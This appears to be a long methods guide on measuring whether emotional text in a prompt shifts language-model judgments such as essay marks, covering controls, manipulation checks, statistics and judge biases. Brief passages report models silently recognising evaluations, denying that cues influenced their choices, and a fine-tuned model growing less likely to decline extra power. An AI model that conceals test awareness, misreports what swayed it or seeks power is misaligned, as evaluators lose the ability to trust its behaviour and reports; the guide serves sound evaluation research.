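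How the prompt introduces the text can matter more than where the text appears. On one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, adding an unrelated passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. When an introductory line called a similar passage a caption "possibly related to the image", 42.0% changed. Writing "Here is some background" above Ruth's account therefore encourages the model to use it.

### Which emotions to use

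Comparing one happy text with one sad text cannot show whether pleasantness or something else changed the model's answer. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety because they differ in valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how agitated it is). Sadness and anger, for example, are both unpleasant, but anger has higher arousal.

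Anger and anxiety score similarly on both scales, but psychologists expect them to push risk estimates in opposite directions, so a test that involves risk should include both emotions.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to name the emotion. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used twelve named emotions in templates such as "Feeling joy, I ...", followed by something the narrator had done. Naming the emotion makes it hard to miss, but adds a word that might have an effect by itself. Another of the paper's templates, "Out of [emotion], ...", supplies a motive, which is relevant to a moral verdict. Ho and colleagues used short scenes that conveyed the feeling without naming it. Scenes are closer to what people write, but harder to match with a neutral text because they contain more events.

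One passage per emotion is too few, since any effect might come from a detail in that passage. *EmoRSS* uses six families of emotional expression with eight templates each, and keeps two templates from every family for validation. An effect that appears only with the templates used to develop a method probably comes from their wording.

### What each control rules out

A baseline with no added text shows the effect of adding any text, so it cannot isolate the effect of emotion. Several studies still use it as their only baseline. Saim and Jiang compare each emotional sentence with the unmodified one, *EmoRSS* mainly uses the request alone for comparison, and the neutral agents in Ho and colleagues' experiment just do the task.

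Emotional passages need a neutral control because unemotional text can also change a model's answers. On one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, unrelated Wikipedia passages changed 20.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers and cut the share of "yes" answers by 16.8 percentage points. If those passages had been sad, a researcher without a neutral control could easily have reported that sadness makes the model more negative. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with passages of different lengths, so length alone does not explain it.

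A neutral control has the same length, position and form as the emotional text, so emotion is the main difference between them. In their study of rash plans, Shin and colleagues ran neutral conversations and also a version in which the user gave all the facts in a single message. Average endorsement in the single-message version was 12.2 out of 100. Compared with that version alone, distress would have seemed to add 19.3 points, but it added only 12.9 compared with the neutral conversations. The 6.4-point difference between the two unemotional versions may be chance (p = 0.083), but the neutral control removes it from the estimate either way.

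Emotional stories also tend to be more striking than neutral ones, so they might make an answer worse by distracting the model. A vivid but unemotional passage tests for this. It should be full of colour, noise and odd detail, but its characters should feel little emotion.

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, ran a related test with scrambled text. They gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always failed. When the model got stuck and then received a kind, first-person message that blamed the tool and gave it permission to stop, it gave up on 36% of the tasks, compared with 8% when it received no message. The rate was also 8% when the model received the same words in random order, even though its attention, the internal weighting of earlier words, was higher for the scrambled message than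 for the kind one (0.55 against 0.43).

In this one small model, neither the vocabulary nor the attention it attracted was enough to change behaviour. The kind message was about the task, however, so its effect was not incidental. Permission to stop explains only part of that effect, because an impersonal notice with the same content raised the rate to just 14%. The difference between the two wordings is a reason to keep the speaker and tone constant across versions. Grammatical form can cause similar problems.

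Scrambled text is obviously odd, but a negated version tests the effect of emotion words in normal sentences. "I wasn't sad, and nobody cried" contains "sad" and "cried" but describes no sadness. If it shifts the mark as much as "I was sad, and everybody cried", the words alone are enough to explain the shift.

### The same happiness about something else

When the emotion is about the decision, the experimenter can direct it at something else and measure how much of the effect remains. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) did this with a choice between two groups of people, only one of which could be saved from death. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The researchers ran each choice with no added text, with a sentence favouring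 one group, and with the same sentence favouring the other. They also swapped the order of the options and repeated every comparison eight times.

One of the seven kinds of cue was emotional: "It would make me really happy if you favored {group}." Across five model families, with and without reasoning, it moved the choice rate by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Rerunning the baseline moved the rate by only 1.1 points, so the effect is far larger than the variation between runs.

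This happiness depends on the model's choice, so it is not incidental, and the sentence is in effect a request. Blandfort and colleagues therefore wrote a matched version: "It would make me really happy if {group} preferred the color purple." It keeps the speaker, the happiness and the mention of the group, but contains no request. They tested it on three models, using the choices about gender, wealth and age.

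They measured shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of the two choices. A shift of 1 turns an even split into 73 to 27, and a shift of 3 turns it into 95 to 5. The table gives the average size of the shift regardless of direction, so chance alone would produce values slightly above zero. The last column shows the shift for an unemotional sentence from the same experiment, "I think I heard something about {group} recently."

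| Model | Happy if you favoured the group | Happy if the group preferred purple | Heard something about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.97 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 2.59 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.33 | 1.31 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

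Most of the effect disappears when the request is removed, especially if the models reason first. The remaining effect is large only for Llama without step-by-step reasoning, where a shift of 1.31 would turn an even split into 79 to 21. That shift can't be credited to happiness, because the unemotional sentence moved Llama slightly more. Naming one of the groups seems to be enough. DeepSeek without reasoning shifted more for the purple sentence than for the unemotional one, but the two sentences differ in more than emotion. A cleaner comparison would use "It would be quite typical if {group} preferred the color purple", which removes the happiness and keeps nearly everything else.

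Blandfort and colleagues also tried text with no bearing on the choice. GPT-5.2 normally prefers to save poor people over rich people, and the false equation "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111" weakened that preference by about 11%, even with reasoning on. Neither the equation nor random characters affected DeepSeek with reasoning on.

Their work with negation shows that a negated control may not have the expected effect. A sentence stating that people did *not* prefer saving one group should have the same effect as one stating that they preferred saving the other. For DeepSeek it did in at least 86% of the cases tested, but for GPT-5.2 the figure was as low as 43% on wealth. GPT-5.2 may not have misread the negation, since it tended to shift away from saving rich people when a cue openly favoured them. Still, the experimenter should confirm that the model understands "I wasn't sad" before using it as a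 control.

### Asking the model how it feels

If the sad passage has no effect, the model may be resistant to incidental sadness, or the passage may not have come across as sad. A manipulation check distinguishes these two explanations. The simplest kind examines only the text. Shin and colleagues audited all their conversations and confirmed that emotional language appeared in every distressed version and in none of the others.

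After each scene, Ho and colleagues asked the model to rate its valence from −1 to 1 and its arousal from 0 to 1, and they repeated this 40 times per emotion. Two of the six models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, gave overlapping ratings for anger and sadness. Ho and colleagues left both out of the main experiment because a difference between the angry and sad conditions would have been hard to interpret. Distinct ratings show that a model can tell the emotions apart when asked, but not that it feels anything or that the emotion affects a later judgment.

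Asking participants about their feelings can also spoil the experiment. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn that the question is a new event for participants, who may wonder what it is for. They describe an experiment in which sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with their lives unless the researchers first asked about their feelings. The question apparently led people to connect the sorrow with its real source and discount it. Hauser and colleagues also examined 204 psychology articles with manipulation checks and found that 88% used a verbal check and never varied its position, so this kind of interference could not be detected.

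The same could happen with a model. If the experimenter asks "How did Ruth's account make you feel?" before presenting Tom's essay, the context then contains a question and an answer about emotion, along with a strong hint about the purpose of the test.

Hauser and colleagues recommend checking the material in a separate pilot study. They also suggest running the experiment with and without the check, or using a measure that participants won't notice. Moving the question about emotion to the end is less reliable with people, because the feeling may have faded or participants may infer it from what they have just done. This is easier to solve with models, because the experimenter can copy the conversation as it stood after Ruth's account, ask about emotion in the copy, and have the model mark the essay in the original conversation, which doesn't contain the question.

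*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) checks a model's emotional state both directly and indirectly. The direct check asks the model to pick its current emotional state from nine options. The indirect check has the model continue an ambiguous scene, such as the arrival of a late-night text message from an unknown number, and a second model labels the emotion in the continuation. A gloomy continuation suggests that the earlier sadness carried over, even if neither the prompt nor the continuation mentions feelings.

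Asking a model whether the text influenced it is a poor substitute for measuring the shift. Blandfort and colleagues asked this after the model had chosen, so the question could not affect the choice. In 78% of the cases where a cue of any kind had significantly moved the model's choices opposite to the intended direction, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

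### When the model suspects a test

Psychologists have long worried, perhaps too much, that participants will guess the aim of a study and behave as they think the researcher wants. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the size of the effects.

The concern is greater with models, because recent ones often suspect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model too often said it suspected a test.

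A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the model's replies for the word "test" would have missed most of these cases.

A tragic story followed abruptly by "Now mark this essay" looks much like a psychology experiment, and models have probably read about many of those in training. A model that suspects a test could deliberately ignore the story, which would hide a real effect, or give the answer that human studies would predict, which would create a false one. The story therefore needs an ordinary reason to be there. *EmoRSS* used human and model reviewers to check a sample of its prompts for naturalness. The neutral control needs the same review, because if only the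 sad version looks staged, the two versions differ in how much suspicion they raise as well as in emotion.

### Why telling a model to be sad is a different test

Emotion prompting avoids much of the work of writing test material and controls, because the experimenter just writes "You are feeling very sad" and then asks for the mark. But a model that follows instructions well should mark as it thinks a sad person would. A lower mark therefore shows that the model complied and that it associates sadness with severity, but not how it would mark if sadness were merely present in the context.

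Following the instruction can even produce larger effects than real emotions do, as the fear prompt did in the tests by Tak and colleagues. The method used by Ho and colleagues falls in between. They had each model describe a scene that would produce an emotion, then put that scene into the conversation as the model's own statement to encourage it to adopt the feeling. Results from either method help predict how a model plays a role, but they are weak evidence about Ruth and Tom.

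### One essay, five versions

Suppose the teacher first asks the model to check the spelling in a short piece Ruth wrote for the school magazine. The experimenter supplies the model's reply, which is always "No spelling mistakes". The teacher then pastes in Tom's essay with the instruction "Mark this out of 100 for argument, evidence and structure. Reply with the number only." The first version leaves out the magazine exchange. The other four differ only in Ruth's piece, which is always 30 words long.

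| Version | Ruth's piece |
|---|---|
| No added text | (none) |
| Neutral control | In March my brother moved to Leeds. Mum and I packed his room into nine boxes. I was busy, everybody lifted and carried, and we drove home on the Sunday. |
| Vivid, unemotional | In March my brother moved to Leeds. Mum and I packed his room into nine boxes. A crane swung overhead, welders showered sparks, and we drove home on the Sunday. |
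| Negated feeling | In March my brother moved to Leeds. Mum and I packed his room into nine boxes. I wasn't sad, nobody cried or grieved, and we drove home on the Sunday. |
| Bereavement | In March my brother died in Leeds. Mum and I packed his room into nine boxes. I was sad, everybody cried and grieved, and we drove home on the Sunday. |

Subtracting the result with no added text from the result with the neutral control gives the effect of having any earlier exchange. The other three comparisons subtract the neutral control result. The bereavement text then gives the shift the experiment is meant to measure, the vivid version gives the effect of a striking passage without emotion, and the negated version gives the effect of the words "sad", "cried" and "grieved" without the feeling. The brother is alive in the negated version because "My brother died and I wasn't sad" would be more disturbing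 than the original.

This example has no counterpart to the sentence about purple, because Ruth's grief is already about something other than Tom's essay. That control would be needed if the teacher had written "I'd be heartbroken if Tom failed", and it might be "I'd be heartbroken if Tom's team lost".

Suppose the average marks over many essays are 75 with no added text, 74 with the neutral control, 70 with the crane and sparks, 74 with the negated feeling and 68 with the bereavement. The bereavement passage lowers the average by six marks relative to the neutral control, but the vivid passage without emotion lowers it by four. The remaining two marks would point to grief only if the manipulation check showed that the vivid and bereavement passages were about equally striking. If the vivid version had scored 74 and the negated version 69, the emotion words would account for most of the drop.

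If only the bereavement version lowered the marks, the word "died" might be the cause instead of the emotion. No other version mentions a death, and Tom's essay is about a war, so the word might affect how the model reads it. To check this, the experimenter could repeat the test with essays on photosynthesis, or have Ruth write that the previous owner of the house died in 1911.

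## Measuring the shift and reading a null result

A model can give the same essay different marks on two runs of the same prompt, so if Tom's classmates score slightly lower after a passage about a bereavement, the cause may be chance. If they score about the same, the passage may have no effect, or the experimenter may have used too few essays to detect one. A few standard calculations help distinguish these cases.

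### The average shift and its uncertainty

For essay i, the shift is the mark with the sad passage in the context minus the mark with the neutral control:

dᵢ = sᵢ(sad) − sᵢ(neutral)

The average of the n shifts estimates the effect. Its standard error measures how much that average would vary from one set of n essays to another:

SE = SD(d) / √n

Here SD(d) is the standard deviation of the shifts. The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

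Suppose a model scores 200 essays from 1 to 10 under three conditions. The average is 6.90 with no added text, 6.78 with a neutral passage and 6.70 with a sad one. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 in every comparison, the standard error of each mean difference is 0.8/√200, or about 0.057.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sad minus no added text | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
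| Neutral minus no added text | −0.12 | −0.23 to −0.01 |
| Sad minus neutral (the shift) | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

The neutral passage accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 drop in marks, and chance could explain the remaining 0.08. A researcher who left out the neutral passage would attribute the whole drop to sadness and report an interval well clear of zero.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences whenever two sets of scores cover the same questions. Essays differ a lot in quality, and subtracting two marks for the same essay removes most of that variation. If the marks themselves had a standard deviation of 1.5, comparing 200 essays in one condition with 200 different essays in the other would give an interval of ±0.29 instead of ±0.11.

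Marking each essay several times and averaging the results also reduces noise, but only the noise from randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong answers, a second run cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further runs can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so only more questions will reduce it.

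Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, unless the model will be used that way. At zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering "yes" will do so every time, which hides how close the decision was.

### Counting changed verdicts

When the answer is a category, such as pass or fail, the flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions. Verdicts can also flip between two runs of the same prompt, so a flip rate alone doesn't show bias. Suppose 12 of the 200 essays change verdict when the sad passage replaces the neutral one, and 11 change when the neutral prompt is run a second time. The flip rate is 6% with the sad passage and 5.5% with no change to the prompt.

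Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract this background rate to get the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate between conditions − flip rate between identical runs

The excess here is 0.5 percentage points. With 200 essays, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +5 points, so the flips are less informative than the marks. Weng and colleagues decided beforehand that 5% was the smallest excess worth acting on. When they reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, the excess reached 9.1% for one of four small model judges.

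The background rate has to come from the same model and task. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four model judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. A flip rate of 6% would therefore be far above the background rate for Haiku, but probably just normal variation for Sonnet.

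Subtracting the background rate can hide an effect if the judge is very noisy. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often judges agreed with themselves when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. On a task that asked for a rating from 1 to 5, one DeepSeek judge agreed with itself 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same. The difference is almost zero, but the judge changed more than a third of its ratings even when the wording stayed the same, and that much noise could hide an effect of rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about a judge on a task where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

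The direction of the flips matters too. Between identical runs, changes from pass to fail should be about as common as changes from fail to pass. McNemar's test, which *Context Over Content* (2026) applies to paired verdicts, checks for an imbalance. If the 12 flips split 7 to 5, the difference is consistent with chance (p = 0.77). If 10 went from pass to fail and 2 went the other way, p would be 0.04. That would suggest that the sad passage makes the model harsher, even though the excess flip rate is close to zero.

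### Essays and passages are both samples

The standard error above accounts for variation among essays but not among sad passages. If the same passage preceded all 200 essays, the interval of −0.19 to +0.03 applies only to that passage, and another account of a death might have a different effect.

Psychologists have the same problem when they show many people a few pictures or stories. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes it in its subtitle as "pervasive but largely ignored". The remedy is to use several passages, each with its own neutral control, and to treat them as a sample from all the passages the experimenter might have written. If essay i follows passage pair j, the shift is

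dᵢⱼ = δ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here δ is the average effect of sad text, aᵢ and bⱼ are how far the effect departs from that average for essay i and passage pair j, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. This is a mixed-effects model because it combines a fixed effect, δ, which the experimenter wants to know, with random variation from several sources.

Suppose the effects of different passages have a standard deviation of 0.15 marks. With one passage, that variation alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about ±0.29 marks, and adding essays doesn't reduce it. Using ten passages reduces it to about ±0.09. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that with as few as eight stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect can level off well below 100%, however many people take part. They cite a research area in which the average study had 80 participants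 but only 12 stimuli.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that score recorded speech, fits a mixed-effects model to the effect of a speaker's emotional delivery:

score ~ emotion + (1 | speaker) + (1 | text)

The terms in brackets give each speaker and each text its own baseline score. The formula assumes, however, that emotion has the same effect on all of them. For sad passages the experimenter should let the effect vary as well:

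score ~ sad + (sad | essay) + (sad | passage pair)

Five rewordings of one bereavement should be treated as one group, not five independent passages, because they share the same events. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six versions of each question and treats each set of six as one independent unit. Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller describes a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

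Related models are not independent evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, seven of them from one company. The results would have supported a practically important effect of wording on all four tasks if each judge had been counted separately. When the judges were grouped by company, the evidence was strong enough to support that conclusion on only two tasks.

### Testing many emotions and models

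Six emotions tested on five models make 30 comparisons. If emotion had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 79%.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest of the 30 p-values with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, accepting results until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/30, then accepts the k results with the smallest p-values.

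The choice of correction can change how many models show a significant effect. Shin and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg on their six models and found a significant effect of distress in five. Their p-values for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.024 and 0.041, which would not be significant under Holm's method, so only three models would remain. Holm suits a claim about a particular model, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for models worth testing again. Either correction has to cover every comparison the researcher ran. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects across all of them, including any the researcher might prefer not to report.

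### Showing that a shift is too small to matter

The 95% interval for the sad passage includes zero, but that alone does not show that the passage had no effect. An experiment with ten essays would almost certainly have given an interval that included zero too.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to support a claim of no meaningful effect. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop larger than the margin and the other to rule out a rise larger than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the marks are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the shift to lie entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

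In the example, suppose the experimenter fixed a margin of 0.2 marks beforehand. The 90% interval for the shift is −0.08 ± 1.645 × 0.057, or −0.17 to +0.01, which lies inside ±0.2. The result is therefore positive evidence that the sad passage has no importantly different effect from a neutral one.

The same data would have been inconclusive with a margin of 0.1, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the experimenter justifies the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that there is no universal rule, and suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision. If the model gives whole marks, an average drop of 0.2 could mean that one essay in five loses a full mark. A teacher might reasonably find that unacceptable and ask for a tighter margin.

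A margin chosen after seeing the results is not a real test, because it can always be made wide enough to include them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) set its margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a five-point scale, to show that people rated altered answers as equal in quality to the originals. Kaplan reports the largest change that each null result does not rule out, so readers can apply their own margins, and discloses that the study's reference values were not fixed before the measurements.

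A shift can be statistically significant and still negligible. With 2,000 essays instead of 200, an average shift of −0.08 would have a 95% interval of about −0.12 to −0.04, which excludes zero but lies well inside the margin of 0.2. The effect of weather on life satisfaction is similarly detectable but tiny.

### How many essays are enough

The number of essays needed depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level,

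n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD(d)² / δ²

The two numbers in brackets add up to 2.8, so an experiment can reliably detect shifts of about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 essays, that is 0.16 marks.

The pooled estimate of disgust's effect on moral judgment in people, d = 0.11, is a sensible effect size to plan for. If each condition uses different essays, the experimenter needs 2 × 2.8²/0.11², or about 1,300 essays per condition. If every essay appears in both conditions and the average shift is 0.11 standard deviations of the paired differences, the experimenter needs 2.8²/0.11², or about 650 pairs.

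The two uses of 0.11 refer to different standard deviations. The human estimate divides by the standard deviation of the judgments, while the paired calculation divides by that of the differences, which is usually smaller for a consistent model. In the example, the marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, so an effect of 0.11 is 0.165 marks. Dividing that by 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences, gives a standardised paired difference of 0.21, and about 185 essays would be enough to detect it. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports a paired Cohen's d for answers rescored after meaningless text was added. To interpret a paired d, the reader needs to know which standard deviation was used.

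Showing equivalence requires a separate sample-size calculation. If the true shift were zero, about 140 essays would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.2 marks. A margin of 0.1 would require about 550, because halving the margin quadruples the number of essays needed. All these figures leave out the variation between passages, which requires more passages as well.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable effect for each judge and task. In 36 of 87 cases the estimate was smaller than that, and they call those cases "uninformative rather than null".

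### Results that wrongly suggest no effect

Ceiling effects can hide a shift in a model's marks, as they can in people's. On a benchmark that Ayyagari used, the average score was 9.58 out of 10. Many top marks in the neutral condition are a sign of a ceiling effect.

The average shift can be zero even when individual marks change, as it would be if the sad passage raised half the marks by 0.5 and lowered the other half by 0.5. The standard deviation of the paired differences would still rise, from 0.8 between two neutral runs to about 0.94. Averaging over different kinds of question can also dilute an effect. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, a model trained on harmful medical advice became about 18 points less likely to turn down extra power or resources, but its overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change.

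A coarse scale can also hide a shift that would show in the model's probability of answering "pass". *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged model judges over several turns and found that yes-or-no verdicts mostly changed at the first challenge or not at all, while ratings drifted gradually.

Replies that stop early can make a model look unaffected, as two models did at first in the study by Shin and colleagues. Very short replies and missing final answers are the warning signs. Other replies never give a verdict in the required form. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found that one small model gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs. If the sad passage makes unusable replies more common, dropping them leaves different essays in the two conditions, so the experimenter should report the number missing from each.

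The model may also never have registered the text, for example because the software cut it from a long conversation, which a manipulation check will detect. The experimenter should also run a positive control, a change that should affect the marks, such as deleting an essay's best paragraph. If the marks do not fall, the test is too insensitive for its null result to be informative.

A null result may hold only for one setting. Kaplan trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned down extra power or resources 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on good advice, a difference well within chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. This effect came from training rather than from text in the context, but it is a good reason to test emotional passages with reasoning both on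 and off.

### Results that wrongly suggest an effect

Reusing one passage for every essay can easily produce a false positive. With several passages, the experimenter can calculate the shift separately for each. If nine of ten passages leave marks unchanged and one lowers them by a full point, the experimenter should check what is unusual about that passage before attributing the drop to sadness.

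The wording of the marking instruction can matter in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed on several of the questions. So an effect of sadness that appears under only one wording is weak evidence.

When the model gives advice instead of a number, researchers often have a second model score the reply. If the scorer also reads the user's distress, the emotion may affect the scorer instead of the model being tested. Kaplan argues that a scorer's biases cancel out in a comparison if they are the same on both sides, but they are not the same when distress appears on only one side. Shin and colleagues showed their scorer only the replies, and got a similar effect when a model from another company rescored them (13.9 points instead of 12.9). A reply that opens with condolences can still reveal that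 the user was distressed. Scoring a version without the condolences shows whether they affect the score.

Selective reporting is harder to spot from outside. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which choosing models and prompts to get a desired answer could have reversed the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Warning signs include an unexplained choice of model or emotion, and a p-value just under 0.05 reported without the number of tests run.

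### From results to conclusions

In this table, "the margin" is a margin fixed before the experiment. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of both essays and passages, except where noted.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for sad minus neutral excludes zero, and the whole 90% interval lies beyond the margin | Sad text of this kind moves the marks by enough to matter. |
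| The 95% interval excludes zero, and the 90% interval crosses the margin | Sad text moves the marks, but the shift may be too small to matter. |
| The 95% interval excludes zero, and the 90% interval lies inside the margin | Sad text moves the marks by too little to matter. |
| The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval lies inside the margin | Any shift is too small to matter for this model, task and setting. |
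| The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval crosses the margin | The experiment is inconclusive and needs more essays or passages. |
| Sad text differs from no added text but is equivalent to neutral text, as with the 200 essays | Adding a passage lowers the marks, and sadness adds nothing important. |
| The average is steady, but verdicts flip clearly more often than between two neutral runs | The sad text changes individual verdicts in both directions. |
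| The flip rate matches that between two neutral runs, and the flips are balanced | The flips give no evidence of an effect beyond the model's own noise. |
| A shift or an equivalence result comes from a single passage | The result applies to that passage only. |
| There is no shift, but the manipulation check or the positive control failed | The experiment supports no conclusion about incidental sadness. |

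## Grades given by model judges

A model judge either scores each item on its own or chooses between items placed side by side. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, call these methods pointwise and pairwise. The two can give conflicting results, as when a judge gives one essay 5 and another 4, then prefers the second when it sees them together. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

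Whether a model judge marks essays one at a time (pointwise) or chooses the better of two (pairwise) affects which biases can appear. If a sad document earlier in the conversation lowers every essay's mark by six, all the pointwise marks will be wrong, but pairwise choices need not change because both essays lose the same amount. A sad note attached to only one of the essays can distort either kind of judgment.

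In the teacher's conversation, irrelevant emotion could come from three places. Tom might write his essay in an angry or mournful tone. He might attach a note about his terrible week. Or Ruth's account of her brother's death might still be in the context when the model reaches his essay. Researchers have studied tone the most, and it is the hardest of the three to call irrelevant.

### Emotional tone inside the answer

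*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports the best-known test. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers, one clearer than the other, to each of a set of maths and science questions with definite answers. It then rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Six model judges chose between the answers before and after the rewrite. The robustness rate is the share of pairs for which the choice stayed the same. When the judges saw an unchanged pair twice, they repeated their choice at least 97% of the time, so chance explains few of the changed choices.

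The table averages the robustness rates of the six judges.

| Tone | Better answer rewritten | Worse answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 72% | 92% |
| Sad | 36% | 94% |
| Angry | 36% | 95% |
| Fearful | 34% | 95% |

The judges were biased against emotional answers, which explains the gap between the columns. Adding anger to the worse answer therefore leaves the verdict unchanged and makes the judge look robust, while adding it to the better answer can reverse the verdict. The paper's overall sentiment scores, between 65% and 80% for each judge, average the two cases and hide most of the effect. ChatGPT, the oldest model, was the least affected. It kept about 65% of its choices when the better answer became sad, angry or fearful, while the other five kept between 24% and 38%.

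In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two explanations of why "laughter" would not appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". It preferred the more formal one. After an angry rewrite added phrases such as "Get it right!" to that explanation, Claude chose the other one, saying "the confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users". Both versions of the formal explanation wrongly placed "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, but Claude called both accurate.

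Claude's stated reason is defensible if the task is to pick the more helpful answer, since few people want a word's meaning explained to them angrily. It would be a poor reason to take marks off a maths solution. Whether such a preference counts as a bias therefore depends on what the judge was instructed to assess.

Newer models have the same preference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated the tests on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on two from the original study. The newer models showed almost no tendency to favour an answer for its position, but emotional tone affected them at least as much as the older ones. The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the better answer was made emotional,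 the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of emotion itself. The original answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and a rewrite full of outrage or dread can easily make the clearer answer less clear, in which case a judge may be right to switch. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and two of their other results are consistent with it. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every judge and others changed almost none, which suggests that some harmed clarity more than others. Emotional rewrites also changed confident decisions, while most of the other irrelevant cues they tested mainly changed close ones. To settle the question, researchers would need rewrites that keep clarity constant, or human verdicts on the same pairs.

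### Notes and pleas attached to the answer

A note outside the answer avoids the problem of clarity, because the answer stays the same. *Justice or Prejudice?* tested distraction by adding a sentence to the judge's instructions saying that one of the two assistants "loves eating pasta, especially with homemade tomato sauce". Judges changed their verdicts more often with the sentence than between identical runs, by margins ranging from about 4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 to 19 for ChatGPT. The sentence isn't emotional, so the effect of a note about a bereavement could be attributed to grief only if it were larger than this one.

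Lukassen and colleagues added such a control to another of the tests. The original study attached notes describing one assistant as, for example, a refugee or a Muslim believer, and the new control described it as a software engineer. Among the typed decision models, the median excess flip rate was about 3 points for the identity notes and 4 for the software engineer note, so the effect seems to come from adding any note at all. The pasta sentence did not bias any of these models by the researchers' standard, which required an excess clearly above 5 points.

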